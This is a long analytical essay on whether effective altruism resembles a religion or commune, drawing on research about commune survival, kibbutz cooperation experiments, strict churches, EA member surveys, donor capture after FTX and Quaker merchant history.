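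Religious belief might also help communes last, even without any rules. Bader and colleagues describe an argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge that members of a secular commune can see whether the better life it promises has arrived, while a religious commune can put off its main reward until the next life. Religion also gives leaders authority that doesn't depend on winning every argument.

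Bader and colleagues tested religion's effect on commune survival by tracing 454 communes from a 1995 directory to 2000, by which time 85 had disbanded. When they compared communes of similar age and size, with similar arrangements for land, income, meals and leadership, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that earlier researchers had almost invariably been wrong.

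Their own figures are less decisive. Religious communes had odds of surviving about 1.8 times those of secular communes in the simple comparison, and still about 1.5 times with the other factors included. Missing data cut the sample from 454 communes to 233 for the second estimate, which made it harder to tell an effect of that size from chance. The religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion helps communes last, their age is partly a result of religion, and holding age constant hides some of the effect. Another 96 communes could not be traced, and many had probably closed.

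The study also found no significant effect for the demands it could measure. The survival rate was 88 per cent for communes with a joining fee and 83 per cent for the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Required income sharing, which is a demand on the better-off and a kind of insurance for everyone else, made almost no difference.

Size, age and land did matter. Communes with twice as many members had about 39 per cent higher odds of survival. Communes that owned all their land had odds about two and a half times those of the others, which rented, relied on a trust or lived on property belonging to some of their members. One Californian commune closed when its land was sold. Bader and colleagues had expected land ownership to matter, partly because a single owner who loses interest can ruin everyone. Communes that owned their land may just have been wealthier, and the study can't separate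 the effect of wealth from that of security. But of all the commune findings, this is the closest to the argument about institutional crystallisation, and it has little to do with strictness or faith. Only 37 per cent of the religious communes owned their land, against nearly 58 per cent of the others.

### Prayer in the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members traditionally share work, property and income. Most are secular and some are religious. The two kinds make a useful comparison because they gave members similar private benefits, such as housing, schooling and lifelong security, but differed in belief and ritual.

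Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle ran experiments in both. They anonymously paired members of the same kibbutz and told each pair that an envelope held 100 shekels. Each person decided how much to take. If the two amounts came to more than 100, neither got anything. If they came to less, the experimenters increased what was left by half and split it equally between the two. Taking little meant trusting the other person to do the same.

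Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones after Sosis and Ruffle allowed for differences such as age. The clearest result was among religious men, who took less than religious women, and those who went to communal prayer most often took the least. In secular kibbutzim, men and women behaved much alike. Orthodox Jewish men are expected to pray in a group three times a day, while most of the rituals required of women take place at home. Belief alone would not produce this pattern, since the women were believers too. The experiments therefore bear most directly on collective ritual, which is demanding but also lets neighbours see each other regularly.

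The men who prayed most may have been more cooperative to begin with. Nobody assigned people to synagogues at random, and a kibbutz member who dislikes daily prayer can cut back or leave. Such screening would produce the same result, as it did in the laboratory. Henrich proposes instead that people are more likely to adopt a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it. If so, the ritual itself might create some of the commitment, and a group could use it to create believers as well as to select them.

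### What churches demand and what they provide

Iannaccone's theory became part of an older argument about American churches. In 1972 Dean Kelley, a researcher for the National Council of Churches, tried to explain why conservative denominations were growing while liberal ones shrank. He thought strict churches were better at giving people meaning, and that "the stricter the stronger" held without limit. In 1994 Iannaccone argued instead that strict churches are stronger because they reduce free riding, and that strictness has diminishing returns.

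The sociologist Gerald Marwell replied in 1996 with a comment called *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*. The club of 100 illustrates his objection. After the rule, average hours rise from 5 to 8, so the group would look stronger in a survey of members. But the average rises partly because the least active people have left, and the club now does a fifth less work in total. Strict churches require high attendance and giving, so high levels of either per member can't by themselves show that strictness makes a church more likely to grow or last.

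Studies of church growth have given mixed results. Ferguson (2014), in *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, used one survey to identify which prohibitions appealed to different kinds of Protestant and another, from 2000, to identify which congregations were growing. Liberal Protestants had much the same views on alcohol as people with no religion, but were more likely to disapprove of sex before marriage. Prohibitions were associated with growth only where they matched the preferences of the people a church was likely to recruit. Flynn (2010), in *Are strict churches really stronger?*, a master's thesis, used the same survey of congregations and found only limited support for the claim that strict churches grow faster. The thesis did not find conclusive evidence that they grow by getting more activity out of their members, which Iannaccone's explanation requires.

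The growth of conservative churches also has a demographic explanation. Mathisen's *Tell Me Again* reviews work by Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde, who traced that growth largely to family size. Ferguson cites a later study in which strictness still had an effect after allowing for births, so demography probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

Others point to large churches that ask for little. According to a commentary published by Beliefnet (2000), most strict denominations don't grow, and the thriving ones offer more than they demand, including racquetball courts on church property. According to a book reviewed in Christianity Today, the popular evangelical preachers it covered ran ministries with little strictness, though four of their churches were among the largest in the country. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, accepts that the club theory works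 well for strict sects but finds it less satisfactory for groups that make moderate demands.

The political scientist Anthony Gill offers a partial answer in *Of Credence and Collective Action* (2019). Very large churches often let anyone attend but require much more of people who want full membership. Newcomers can enjoy the music without any commitment, while core members have their own rules and rewards. Carvalho describes work by Michael McBride in which churches have a reason to tolerate some free riding, because people acquire a taste for religion by taking part. A church that demanded full commitment on the first day would turn away many people who might have become committed later.

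Gill also describes what churches give back. They offer company, and many keep a benevolence fund for members who lose a job or fall ill. The fund needs more protection, because one more person at a social evening takes little from the others, but money paid to one family is not there for the next. An open fund would attract people who come only to draw on it. Gill reports that the stricter congregations, which have fewer such people, are also very effective at helping members through hardship. Strict rules protect the fund, and a movement that wanted a hardship fund without them would have to control access in some other way, for instance by asking for a record of contributions.

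He also thinks local churches have an advantage over charities that employ specialists. A minister's job is to run the congregation, so if the food bank is no longer needed, the volunteers can move to childcare and the minister still has a job. The staff of a single-issue charity depend on that issue continuing to attract money. This argument is based more on incentives than on measurement, but it may explain why a parish can survive the failure of any one project.

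### Congregations without a creed

The decline of the Sunday Assembly suggests that company and ritual may not be enough to make a secular congregation last as well as a religious one. The comedians Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans started the Assembly, the best-known recent secular congregation, in London in January 2013. Its meetings have pop songs, a talk, a moment of silence and tea afterwards, and it has no doctrine. It spread quickly to other cities and countries. In 2019 *The Atlantic* reported that the number of chapters had fallen from 70 to about 40 in three years, and monthly attendance from about 5,000 in 2016 to about 3,500 in 2018.

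The Sunday Assembly gave its members a private benefit, mostly company, and asked for little in return. Its decline fits both the view that free riders wear out the few who do the work and the view that congregations need a shared faith. It was also a young organisation run largely by volunteers, and new organisations of every kind often fail. Many churches with firm beliefs lost members over the same years. The case shows only that good company and regular meetings don't reliably keep a group going.

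In Bet On It's *The Debate*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Iannaccone's theory explains membership in general and would apply equally well to chess clubs, because it leaves out doctrine, the most obvious difference between a religion and a fraternity. The laboratory result shows that screening doesn't need doctrine, but the nineteenth-century communes suggest that groups may need it to survive for decades.

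### From communes to a movement of professionals

Someone who left a nineteenth-century commune could lose home, work and friends all at once. Most people in a loose movement of donors and professionals have an outside employer and many outside friends, so they lose less by leaving and the movement has less power over them. It may not need that power, since its members don't have to farm together or share a kitchen.

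Strict rules could even harm such a movement. Carvalho and Mark Koyama studied groups whose members can contribute time or money. Where wages are low, the group does best with rules that keep members away from outside work, because it wants their time. Where wages are high, it does better to relax the rules so that members can earn and donate more. They use this to explain why Jewish communities responded to emancipation in the nineteenth century with a liberal Reform movement in Germany but a stricter ultra-Orthodoxy in Eastern Europe. On this reasoning, a movement that asks well-paid people for a tenth of their income would harm itself by keeping them away from outside work.

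A pledge like that is still costly and may still keep out the half-hearted. But the 8 hours that committed members gave in the example benefited the other members, while money for bed nets goes to strangers. Giving that money can show that the donor is serious, and it does a great deal of good, but it doesn't pay for a colleague's sick leave or replace a lost job. A movement can therefore ask a lot of people without having much to give back to them, and we can learn little from the research on churches and communes about how long such a group will last.

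## What did effective altruism give its members and donors?

By 2022 effective altruism gave some of its members salaries, flights, free offices and most of their friends. A student could be paid to run a university group and could fly to conferences at a funder's expense. In 2013, by contrast, the Centre for Effective Altruism worked from a poorly lit basement under an estate agent, offered starting salaries of £15,000 and served the same lunch of baguettes and hummus every day. It could pay its first staff only because MacAskill lent it £7,000, his entire savings. Whether the later benefits made the movement more stable depends on who received them and how far they could count on them.

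### What people received

Clark and Wilson's material, solidary and purposive incentives cover most of what was on offer.

| Kind | Benefit | Who got it | Did it depend on belonging? | Did it rest on a few funders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Salaries | Staff of the movement's organisations | Partly, since employers looked for people already involved | Mostly |
| Material | Grants and scholarships | Researchers, founders, student organisers | Not formally, though sharing the funder's priorities helped | Yes |
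| Material | Flights, retreats, dinners | Students and conference-goers | Loosely, since curiosity was often enough | Yes |
| Material | Offices and lodging | Staff, grantees and visitors in a few places | Mostly | Mostly |
| Solidary | Friends, partners, shared houses | The most involved, above all in the main cities | To find them, yes; to keep them, less so | No |
| Solidary | Conferences and local groups | People who won a place or lived near a group | Loosely | Mostly |
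| Solidary | Standing in the movement | Leaders, large donors, well-known writers | Yes | Partly |
| Purposive | Satisfaction of giving well | Donors anywhere | No | No |
| Purposive | A sense of doing vitally important work | Mainly people who worked on the causes full time | Partly | Partly, where the work needed a salary |

Effective altruism had no dues or membership cards, and anyone could use the name. A veteran who paid dues to the American Legion was entitled to its insurance, whereas employers and grantmakers decided who received almost all the material benefits in the table. Someone who had given away a tenth of their income for ten years had no better claim to a grant than a clever student who had first heard of the movement a term earlier. Olson's selective incentives reward people for having contributed, but these benefits mostly went to people whom a funder expected to contribute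 later.

Effective altruism also had little resembling a church's benevolence fund. A member who lost a job could turn to friends or apply for another grant, but nobody was obliged to help.

### Who had the jobs, and who felt at home

The best evidence on jobs comes from the movement's own survey, which was open to anyone who identified with effective altruism. In 2019, when Rethink Charity ran the survey, 207 respondents worked at an effective altruist organisation and 296, about 15 per cent, had done so at some point. Another 607, roughly three for every current employee, had never had such a job but had applied for one or planned to seek one. Asked what kept them from getting more involved, 23 per cent said that it was too hard to get a job in the movement, and 29 per cent said that too few openings suited them. Half of those who described their career plans had only one plan.

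The jobs don't seem to have gone to a particular social type, at least within a movement that was already mostly white, male and highly educated. Staff and former staff resembled other respondents in race and gender, and a slightly smaller share of them had attended a top-20 university (17 per cent against 20). But committed people are more likely to fill in a survey, so the share of the whole movement that had held these jobs was probably below the survey's 15 per cent.

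More people benefited from the company of other effective altruists than from salaries. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 39 per cent of respondents named personal contact with other effective altruists among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, more than named any organisation. Personal contact was also the influence that respondents most often said had harmed their involvement (13 per cent), and the only one that a majority said had affected, for better or worse, whether they would stay. About 63 per cent agreed that the community helped them have more impact. About 62 per cent agreed that they felt part of it, so more than a third did not, even among people who chose to answer a survey for effective altruists.

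Respondents complained mostly about elitism, a lack of diversity and the movement's choice of causes. When Rethink Priorities asked what held back their impact, they most often mentioned money, followed by the lack of a professional network. People at the centre of the movement had both money and a network.

Sleegers and Moss reported that respondents to *EA Survey 2022* rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.16 out of 10 on average. Highly engaged respondents averaged 7.40 and less engaged ones 6.84, while men averaged 7.31 and everyone else 6.93. People who prioritised longtermist causes over present-day ones also tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.25). These gaps remained when Sleegers and Moss controlled for age, years of involvement and other differences. Effective altruism had improved the mental health of 37 per cent of respondents and worsened that of 16 per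 cent, by their own account, and highly engaged respondents were more likely to report either effect.

None of these gaps is enormous, and the surveys miss people who left in disgust. Rethink Priorities received 2,166 valid responses in 2020, from people with a median age of 27, and acknowledged that nobody knows how well such a sample represents the movement. Some of the 2022 responses came in after FTX collapsed.

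Status was just as uneven among causes. Some members have described effective altruism as a moral marketplace, in which causes compete for donors much as start-ups compete for investors. On this account, attention from governments, the press or outside philanthropists gives a cause symbolic capital, or prestige that helps it attract recruits and more money. Global health and AI safety had a good deal of this prestige, but shrimp welfare and wild animal suffering had almost none outside the movement, so people working on those two causes depended on effective altruist donors and competed mainly with one another. The argument is theoretical and has no figures to support it. If it is right, losing one funder within the movement would do the most damage to causes with no other source of money.

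### The argument over free spending

The new money made many members uneasy. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, Nathan Young (2022) wrote that he had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal that he could now consider applying for a salary five times as large. Over the next two months, members argued at length on the movement's online forum about how the money was affecting them.

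One worry was that the spending looked bad. University groups were buying weekly restaurant dinners and taking students on all-expenses-paid retreats, while the movement told donors that about $5,000 could save a life. Members defended transatlantic flights more often than they defended the movement's ideas, sometimes to the kind of earnest student they most wanted to recruit.

The money also affected people's judgement. When involvement meant giving up money and facing some ridicule, those who stayed had probably thought hard about the ideas. Frugality had kept the half-hearted away, a little like the embarrassing uniform in the theory of religious clubs. By 2022 a first-year student who started a longtermist group could expect pay, travel and free books, and had little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Some organisers admitted that they weren't convinced by longtermism but went where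 the money was. Others joked, or half joked, about pretending to believe to get a free trip. People living on grants might also hesitate to criticise the grantmakers.

The most pessimistic members expected outright grift, and feared it would do more harm than wasting money. They argued that opportunists tend to rise because they put their effort into gaining power while sincere people put theirs into the work. Opportunists prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they tell the people above them whatever keeps the money coming. Sincere members then can't tell which projects are real, and some leave. They based this argument on office politics in large companies. The evidence from effective altruism was thinner: a few overheard remarks that you only had to say the right words, a grantee who conceded that his project barely fitted his donor's aims, and talk of online groups for gaming applications.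 Some members thought the Atlas Fellowship, which offered young people $50,000 with no conditions attached, invited such gaming.

The defenders of spending had good points too. Living on rice and beans suits a healthy 23-year-old but shuts out people with children or no savings. Skimping also wastes staff time. One person who had done hiring said candidates asked why such important work didn't pay far above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much. Grants weren't easy to get either, since the Future Fund turned down more than 95 per cent of the applications to an open call. The Fund had also given independent "regrantors" their own budgets, partly so that people with unusual ideas didn't all need the approval of a single grantmaker, although Bankman-Fried's money funded all of the regrantors.

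Most critics thought most of the spending was worthwhile, and they disagreed with its defenders mainly about how to limit the damage. Nobody measured how many newcomers had come for the money. In the survey that Sleegers and Moss wrote up, people who had joined in 2022 were less sure than earlier joiners that they would still be involved in three years. But newcomers had always been the most likely to leave, long before there was any money to attract them.

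Some members pointed to a cheaper benefit, a hotel in Blackpool that housed effective altruists while they studied or worked on projects. It admitted a high proportion of applicants, but it served vegan food, offered very little cash and was in a town that few ambitious people would choose, which made it unattractive to serious opportunists. Residents also got to know one another much better than a grantmaker knows a grantee.

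### How many people drifted away

In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gathered the available estimates of how many people left effective altruism. He counted someone as having dropped out if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything it considered high-impact.

| Group | Size | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
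| Acquaintances of one member, giving about half their income or the equivalent | 16 | 5 years | 7 fell below that level, but only about 2 left altogether |
| Acquaintances of the same member, giving about 10 per cent | 22 | 5 years | 14 fell below that level |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 3 left and 2 did less |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 years | About 10 left |
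| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 left |
| People whose careers 80,000 Hours thought it had changed most | About 27 | About 2 years | None left |
| People who answered the 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40 per cent had gone |

The survey figure is an inference. About 1,500 people answered the survey in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014. Some of the others may have stayed in the movement but stopped answering surveys. Other early members may have skipped the 2014 survey and answered the 2018 one, which would hide some of the losses. Giving What We Can roughly estimated that 5 per cent of its pledgers dropped out each year, or 23 per cent over five years.

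Todd estimated that about 10 per cent of the 500 or so people with the strongest commitment and social ties would leave or become less involved within five years. The figure rose to 20 per cent for the 2,000 most engaged, 30 per cent for enthusiasts with weaker ties, and 40 per cent for pledgers who had little else to do with the movement. He thought social ties were probably the biggest influence, which fits the theory that private benefits keep people in the movement.

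The low drop-out rate at the centre of effective altruism is less impressive than it looks, because it reflects the movement's funding as well as its members' conviction. Of the 24 speakers at the 2014 retreat, 20 were working at effective altruist organisations six years later, and anyone paid by the movement will naturally appear to be still involved. People who were always going to stay were also more likely to take jobs and make friends in the movement.

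The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021) tried to track retention from its own records. It matched the email addresses of people who had attended its events or used its forum in 2020 against those of people who did so in 2021, and found between 50 and 70 per cent of them. A hand check of 129 conference-goers who worked for effective altruist organisations found that only six had actually left, so 95.3 per cent were retained over a year or so. At that rate, about a fifth would leave in five years, which is close to Todd's estimate for the 2,000 most engaged. But CEA also calculated that it would need a sample of 185 to detect a fall in retention from 95 to 90 per cent, so a check of this size might well have missed a doubling in the rate at which staff left.

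Todd warned that his figures depended on the movement continuing in something like its current form, and that they came from years in which it had grown steadily without a major public scandal. He suggested that people might leave mostly during a scandal, in which case the past record would make the movement look more stable than it was.

### What donors got

Large donors had their own private benefits. In November 2022 the pseudonymous economist eigenrobot asked, in *effective altruism and its future*, why so many charities achieve so little. The same question had interested GiveWell's founders, who thought that charities were badly run and could do better. Eigenrobot suspected that most were good at their real business, which was to provide comfortable jobs for high-status people, who in return helped other high-status people lower their taxes and keep up their reputations. These donors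 pay the wages and care about results only secondarily. A charity that insists on its own priorities loses them, so the arrangement is stable. On this view, a movement that grows rich and fashionable will eventually serve its donors too.

Eigenrobot saw Bankman-Fried as an example of this. He had given to politicians on the committees that oversee the cryptocurrency industry, and to newsrooms likely to cover him. His gifts to effective altruism served a similar purpose by letting him appear ascetic and selfless in public. Eigenrobot wrote that the organisations that took the money had entered a transaction in which "what they were selling was their reputation". Eigenrobot did not say they were wrong to accept the money, given what they knew.

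The essay's other example is a $10 million grant that GiveWell made in August 2022 to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, whose chief executive had until recently been a managing director at GiveWell. Eigenrobot described this as how capture works, but acknowledged that GiveWell had disclosed the connection and that the charity might well be useful. This example is weaker, because a global health evaluator and a global health charity will often want to hire the same people.

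Eigenrobot proposed anonymous giving as a remedy. Donors would pay into a separate body, which would pass the money on perhaps once a quarter, so that a charity could not see who was pleased or displeased with its latest decision. If donors revealed themselves, the charity would return their money and refuse any more from them. At the least, Eigenrobot argued, charities should stop donors from using the charities' reputations to improve their own. Eigenrobot was less confident in some other ideas, such as barring former lobbyists and journalists from decision-making committees, and admitted never having run a charity.

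Anonymity would have stopped Bankman-Fried from using the movement to polish his image, but it would have done less about the other dangers. A charity that doesn't know its donor can't ask where the money came from, so the separate body would have to check, and donors would then have reason to influence that body instead. Hiding the donor's name wouldn't have helped once the money was gone, because a bankruptcy court can trace payments whatever the recipient knew. Some donors are also too big to stay anonymous. The FTX Future Fund, for example, had its donor's company in its name.

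The proposal is also in tension with the argument about fragility. If ordinary charities last because they reward their donors, removing the reward should leave a movement with purer motives but less money. Eigenrobot cheerfully accepted this, saying that if no one would give without influence or flattering publicity, charities would at least have learned something about their role in the world.

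### The members who gained little

The essay annoyed effective altruists who gave a lot and received little. One, who gave away 70 per cent of their income, said that tax planning and reputation played no part in the decision. Giving What We Can had just reached 8,000 pledgers, most of them unknown to the public, and many of the movement's staff earned less than they could have elsewhere and donated part of their pay. Dozens of organisations were independent of one another, and some were saving lives with no connection to Bankman-Fried.

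Others disputed eigenrobot's history. It relied on the writer David Chapman's model of subcultures, in which enthusiasts create something, casual fans join, and exploiters arrive once it is worth exploiting. Bankman-Fried, however, had joined when effective altruism was small and unfashionable, so if he was an exploiter, he started out as an enthusiast. A commenter on eigenrobot's essay objected that the whole purpose was to win respectable allies, since ideas that only eccentrics hold don't change much, and that a rule against lobbyists and journalists would cut the movement off from the people it needed to persuade.

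A more careful version of eigenrobot's claim survives these replies and doesn't require every donor to be selfish. An organisation that relies on a few very large gifts will tend to adapt to the wishes of whoever makes them, and small donors then support an organisation that someone else has steered. Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) gives some idea of the proportions. Even among its own donors, fewer than 1 per cent, a few dozen people, accounted for half of all recorded donations. The indignant members were describing most people in the movement, but most of its money came from the few large donors eigenrobot was describing.

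### Missing rewards, or insecure ones?

By 2022 effective altruism was rewarding some of its members lavishly, and the most pointed internal criticism was that it rewarded newcomers too readily. The evidence therefore doesn't support the simplest version of the fragility argument, that the movement failed to reward its members. But the material rewards went to a minority, mostly at the discretion of a few funders, and members could not earn a lasting right to them by contributing. The people at the centre were best placed to ask questions about a funder, but they also had the most to lose if one failed.

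Friendship and conviction were more widely shared and cost the funders little, but their part in the institutions' fragility is less clear. Friendships would survive the loss of a donor, though friends might see less of each other without the conferences. Members could keep their convictions without a funder, as long as the movement still seemed worth believing in.

Ordinary pledgers are the best test of whether private benefits matter, because they received so few. Todd estimates that they drifted away at four times the rate of the most committed group, as the theory predicts. Yet Giving What We Can was surprised to find that the average recorded donation per pledger rose with the number of years since the pledge, even after allowing for those who dropped out. If 40 of every 100 pledgers stop giving, the other 60 must each give two-thirds more just to keep the total level. Giving What We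 Can relied partly on donors' own reports and did not assume that the pattern would last. Rising salaries may explain some of the increase, but donations continued over those years even though pledgers had almost no private reason to give.

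## How far did effective altruism work like a religion?

Effective altruism asked its pledgers for a tenth of their income, as many churches ask their members. Like a religion, it also had books that committed members were expected to know, stories of conversion and an account of how the world might end. But it had hardly any ritual, little power to discipline its members, little to offer families and no duty to help a member in trouble, and most people could leave without losing much. Some critics think these missing features keep a religion's members honest and hold it together when things go wrong.

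### The tenth, the books and the end of the world

Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, calls the 10 per cent pledge a tithe, like those in many Jewish, Christian and Mormon traditions, and finds that effective altruists have hardly argued for the figure. They are stricter about where people should give than about how much. MacAskill has conceded that 10 per cent is in a sense "a totally arbitrary number", though he thinks it is achievable and well above what people would otherwise give. Many effective altruists are utilitarians, and Singer's principle, applied in full, would require them to give far more. Christianity has a similar gap between principle and practice. Jesus told a rich man to sell his possessions and give the money to the poor, but churches that ask for a tenth have settled for a rule that an ordinary family can keep.

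Churches usually present the tithe as a duty. MacAskill prefers to describe effective altruism as an optional project, and he cites a 2015 survey in which 80 per cent of leaders thought the movement should not include a "sacrifice component". Berg could not trace that survey. In a 2017 survey of about 1,800 members, more than 56 per cent saw effective altruism as a duty or obligation rather than an opportunity, so on this point members resembled churchgoers more than their leaders wanted.

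Members shared books, including Singer's writing on poverty, MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which is about human extinction. They also shared a vocabulary of "cause areas", "counterfactuals" and QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, a measure of health gained). None of these books worked as scripture. *Doing Good Better* was mostly about global poverty, but seven years later MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, about the distant future, and readers could reject either book and still belong.

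Conversion stories were common. In 2017 a German magazine profiled Carla Zoe Cremer, a 22-year-old who had grown up on a farm near Marburg, and contrasted an old Zoe with a new one. The old Zoe sold fair-trade coffee, gave away the profit and believed that small acts of generosity could change lives. The new Zoe had learned about effective altruism from a friend at Oxford, and put her effort into whatever she thought would help most. Apart from the absence of God, her story resembles a religious testimony. Cremer later became one of the movement's best-known critics. Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me* is an Oxford student's account of going through a programme called Leaf as a teenager and later appearing in its promotional video.

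Longtermism added a concern with the end of the world to effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer observe that the end of humanity and a future utopia have not always received much attention outside religious circles. But religious people may find these ideas easier to live with. Roser's chapter describes a tension between effective altruists' wish to control the world's direction and the Christian habit of giving up control and trusting God. Christians who have done their part can leave the rest to God, but longtermists can always find something more they ought to have done, because they think the outcome depends on what people do now.

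### What a congregation does for its members

A British Quaker who joined effective altruism in 2018 writes in *Fractal altruism and Quakers* (2026) that the movement is half a religion and "doesn't know what the other half is". The writer turned to the Quakers in 2022 because of mental health problems that effective altruism had partly caused. Mormon congregations, called wards, are also a useful comparison, because Mormons, like effective altruists, pay a tithe and expect a time of war and disorder before a glorious future. A family's address determines its ward, which has perhaps 50 to 100 families.

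| Feature | Mormon wards and Quaker meetings | Effective altruism in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual | Mormons hold weekly services and a monthly fast; Quakers sit together in silence | Conferences and dinners; in Berkeley, a winter "Secular Solstice" held by the overlapping rationalist community |
| Discipline | Quaker meetings can investigate members and have often expelled them | The Centre for Effective Altruism could bar people from its events |
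| Families | Both run activities for children | Little beyond what parents arranged themselves |
| Mutual aid | Two Mormons visit each household monthly; money saved by fasting buys food for the hungry | Help from friends, and grants if a funder chose to make them |
| Unpaid jobs | Members take turns, so a former bishop may end up running the nursery | Volunteers ran many local groups; paid staff ran the main organisations |
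| Cost of leaving | In Utah, most of a Mormon's friends are likely to be Mormons | Small for most pledgers; for some staff, a job, a home and most of their friends |

Quaker meetings also have elders who look after members' spiritual lives and a separate group that helps with personal troubles, so nobody has to confide in the person who is urging them to do more. In effective altruism, one person could easily be someone's employer, friend and adviser on how to do more good.

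The members' youth explains some of the gaps, since people in their twenties seldom need childcare or hospital visits. The movement's principles explain others. By effective altruists' own estimate, $5,000 spent on a sick member's rent could instead have saved a stranger's life. They did spend freely on members, but they justified the flights and restaurant dinners as investments in people who would go on to do a great deal of good. That argument is hard to make for a member who is ill and may never work again. Mormons don't need to make it, because looking after the ward is part of their religion.

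### The Quaker merchants

Manidis and Qureshi's *Rented Virtue* (2026) makes the fullest case that these gaps mattered. Will Manidis grew up as a Quaker, and the essay begins with Abraham Darby, a Quaker who smelted iron with coke instead of scarce charcoal at Coalbrookdale in 1709. Quakers financed and managed the works. Darby died in 1717, when his eldest son was six, and his widow died months later. His brother-in-law bought back shares in the business for the children, and Richard Ford, a Quaker who had married Darby's daughter, kept it going until the boy was old enough. Manidis and Qureshi credit the Quaker network and its sense of mutual obligation for the business's survival, though many families without a shared faith would have done the same for orphaned relatives.

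Manidis and Qureshi's larger claim is that strangers could trust Quakers enough to trade with them across an ocean on minimal contracts, because a Quaker who cheated a customer had to answer to his whole community as well as the courts. Quaker shopkeepers charged everyone the same price, and Quaker families put their profits back into the business because they disapproved of display. Manidis and Qureshi insist that none of this was a strategy. Quakers were honest because they thought God required it, and their honesty would have stopped working if they had practised it for profit. According to the essay, Quakers also could not leave their community.

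Manidis and Qureshi argue that effective altruism had a doctrine, demanding standards, a community and an apocalypse, but no "formation", by which they mean the slow shaping of character by practice, company and discipline. A real religion, they write, "does not let you leave when it becomes costly". They conclude that no secular group can keep up a burdensome rule for generations, because its members will eventually ask why they should. Separately, they blame the doctrine for the fraud at FTX. A member of effective altruism's forum recommended the essay for its "many good learnings" in a post titled *Rented Virtue by Will Manidis and Nabeel S. Qureshi*.

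The historical evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Quakers did do well in trade. They were at most 1.6 per cent of London's population around 1700, but ten of the 59 leading merchants in the city's port books for 1686 were Quakers. *Quakers, Coercion and Pre-modern Growth* (Sahle, 2014) tested whether their meetings' discipline explained this success, using 939 cases from about 1660 to 1800 in which London meetings punished a member. Only 168 concerned honesty, and only 19 of those came before 1750. The most common offence was marrying a non-Quaker. The London meetings first expelled someone for bankruptcy in 1754, 45 years after Darby lit his furnace, and Norwich's meeting first expelled someone for debt in 1755.

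Few punishments might only mean that few Quakers misbehaved. To check, Sahle looked for 150 Quaker merchants in public records of bankruptcy and debt. She found eight who had failed between 1697 and 1761. Their meetings had not punished or investigated any of them, although in three cases there is evidence that the meeting knew. Eight is a small number, and an honest merchant can go bankrupt. The Lisbon earthquake ruined one of the eight, James Farmer. He was also a partner in one of the biggest gun manufacturers of the time, and his meeting, though pacifist, seems not to have minded.

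During the Seven Years War, critics accused the Quakers who governed Pennsylvania of using pacifism as a cover for greed, and pamphlets in London attacked Quaker businessmen as war profiteers. Sahle (2018) argues that Quaker meetings then began to police business conduct to repair their reputation. She had earlier put more weight on a general public worry about debt. She found no sign in merchants' letters and diaries from before 1750 that they feared expulsion, though they did fear debtors' prison. Caron, reviewing Sahle's later book in *Esther Sahle, Quakers in the British Atlantic World, c. 1660-1800*, writes that Quakers may have looked unusually successful in commerce because so many of them were merchants.

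Quakers could also leave. One collection of London records includes 71 resignations. People whom a meeting had expelled lost poor relief but could still come to worship. But Sahle's evidence is about formal punishment, and a merchant who did not fear expulsion might still have feared his neighbours' contempt. So Manidis and Qureshi may be right that life among other Quakers made people more honest. The discipline they admire, however, was mostly absent when Quakers were becoming rich, and it came in response to public disgrace.

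Their second argument is that a secular story about the end of the world leaves "no stable middle" between becoming so frantic that ordinary morality seems a luxury and burning out when the catastrophe fails to arrive. Religions have festivals and seasons to regulate the intensity. Some effective altruists did burn out, like the writer who turned to the Quakers. But many pledgers kept giving for years, which looks like a stable middle. Many of them cared more about malaria than about the end of the world, though, so their example is weaker evidence about longtermists.

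### More like Mormons, or just young?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, was friendlier to effective altruism but gave similar advice. In December 2022 he told an audience at the University of St Andrews, by video, that the movement attracted more talented young people than anything else he knew. But he thought effective altruists paid too much attention to their philosophy and too little to who they were. "Demographics is destiny", he said, and the American members were young, coastal, highly educated and much like Democratic Party supporters. He expected the movement to become a branch of Democratic thinking that made philanthropy a bit more global and effective.

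At St Andrews, Cowen said he had recently told another group of effective altruists that they should be more religious, that many of them should be social conservatives, and that they should copy the Mormons. He added that he might now say the Quakers too. He meant voluntary habits that he thought made people better off, and he has elsewhere praised Mormons for saving money, helping one another, valuing families and avoiding alcohol. The earlier group was shocked. Afterwards a woman whispered to him that she was a social conservative and an effective altruist, and asked him not to tell anyone. Cowen cared less about whether the group agreed than that the idea seemed new to them, because nothing in effective altruism's principles requires its members to be social liberals.

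Social conservatives also tend to have more children, so they may have more influence in the long run. Members who discussed the talk objected that children often reject their parents' views, and that a movement can grow by persuasion.

In the same talk, Cowen asked what an effective altruist would do if aliens invaded to take over the Earth's resources. Almost everyone would fight for the humans without working out whether the aliens would be happier. He concluded that nobody can be completely impartial, though he thought people should be much more impartial than they are. An effective altruist who accepts this can support mutual aid among members without having to prove that it is the best use of the money.

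Cowen also doubted the movement's story about the future. He thought the risk of a major nuclear war in any one year was very small, but asked how long the world could keep running that risk. If it were one in 500 a year, for example, the chance of at least one such war in 1,000 years would be about 86 per cent. He therefore gave little weight to plans for colonising the galaxy in 30,000 years. Effective altruists could answer that this is a reason to reduce the risk. Both sides can use arithmetic to argue about the movement's account of the end of the world, but it would be of little use in disputing the Book of Revelation.

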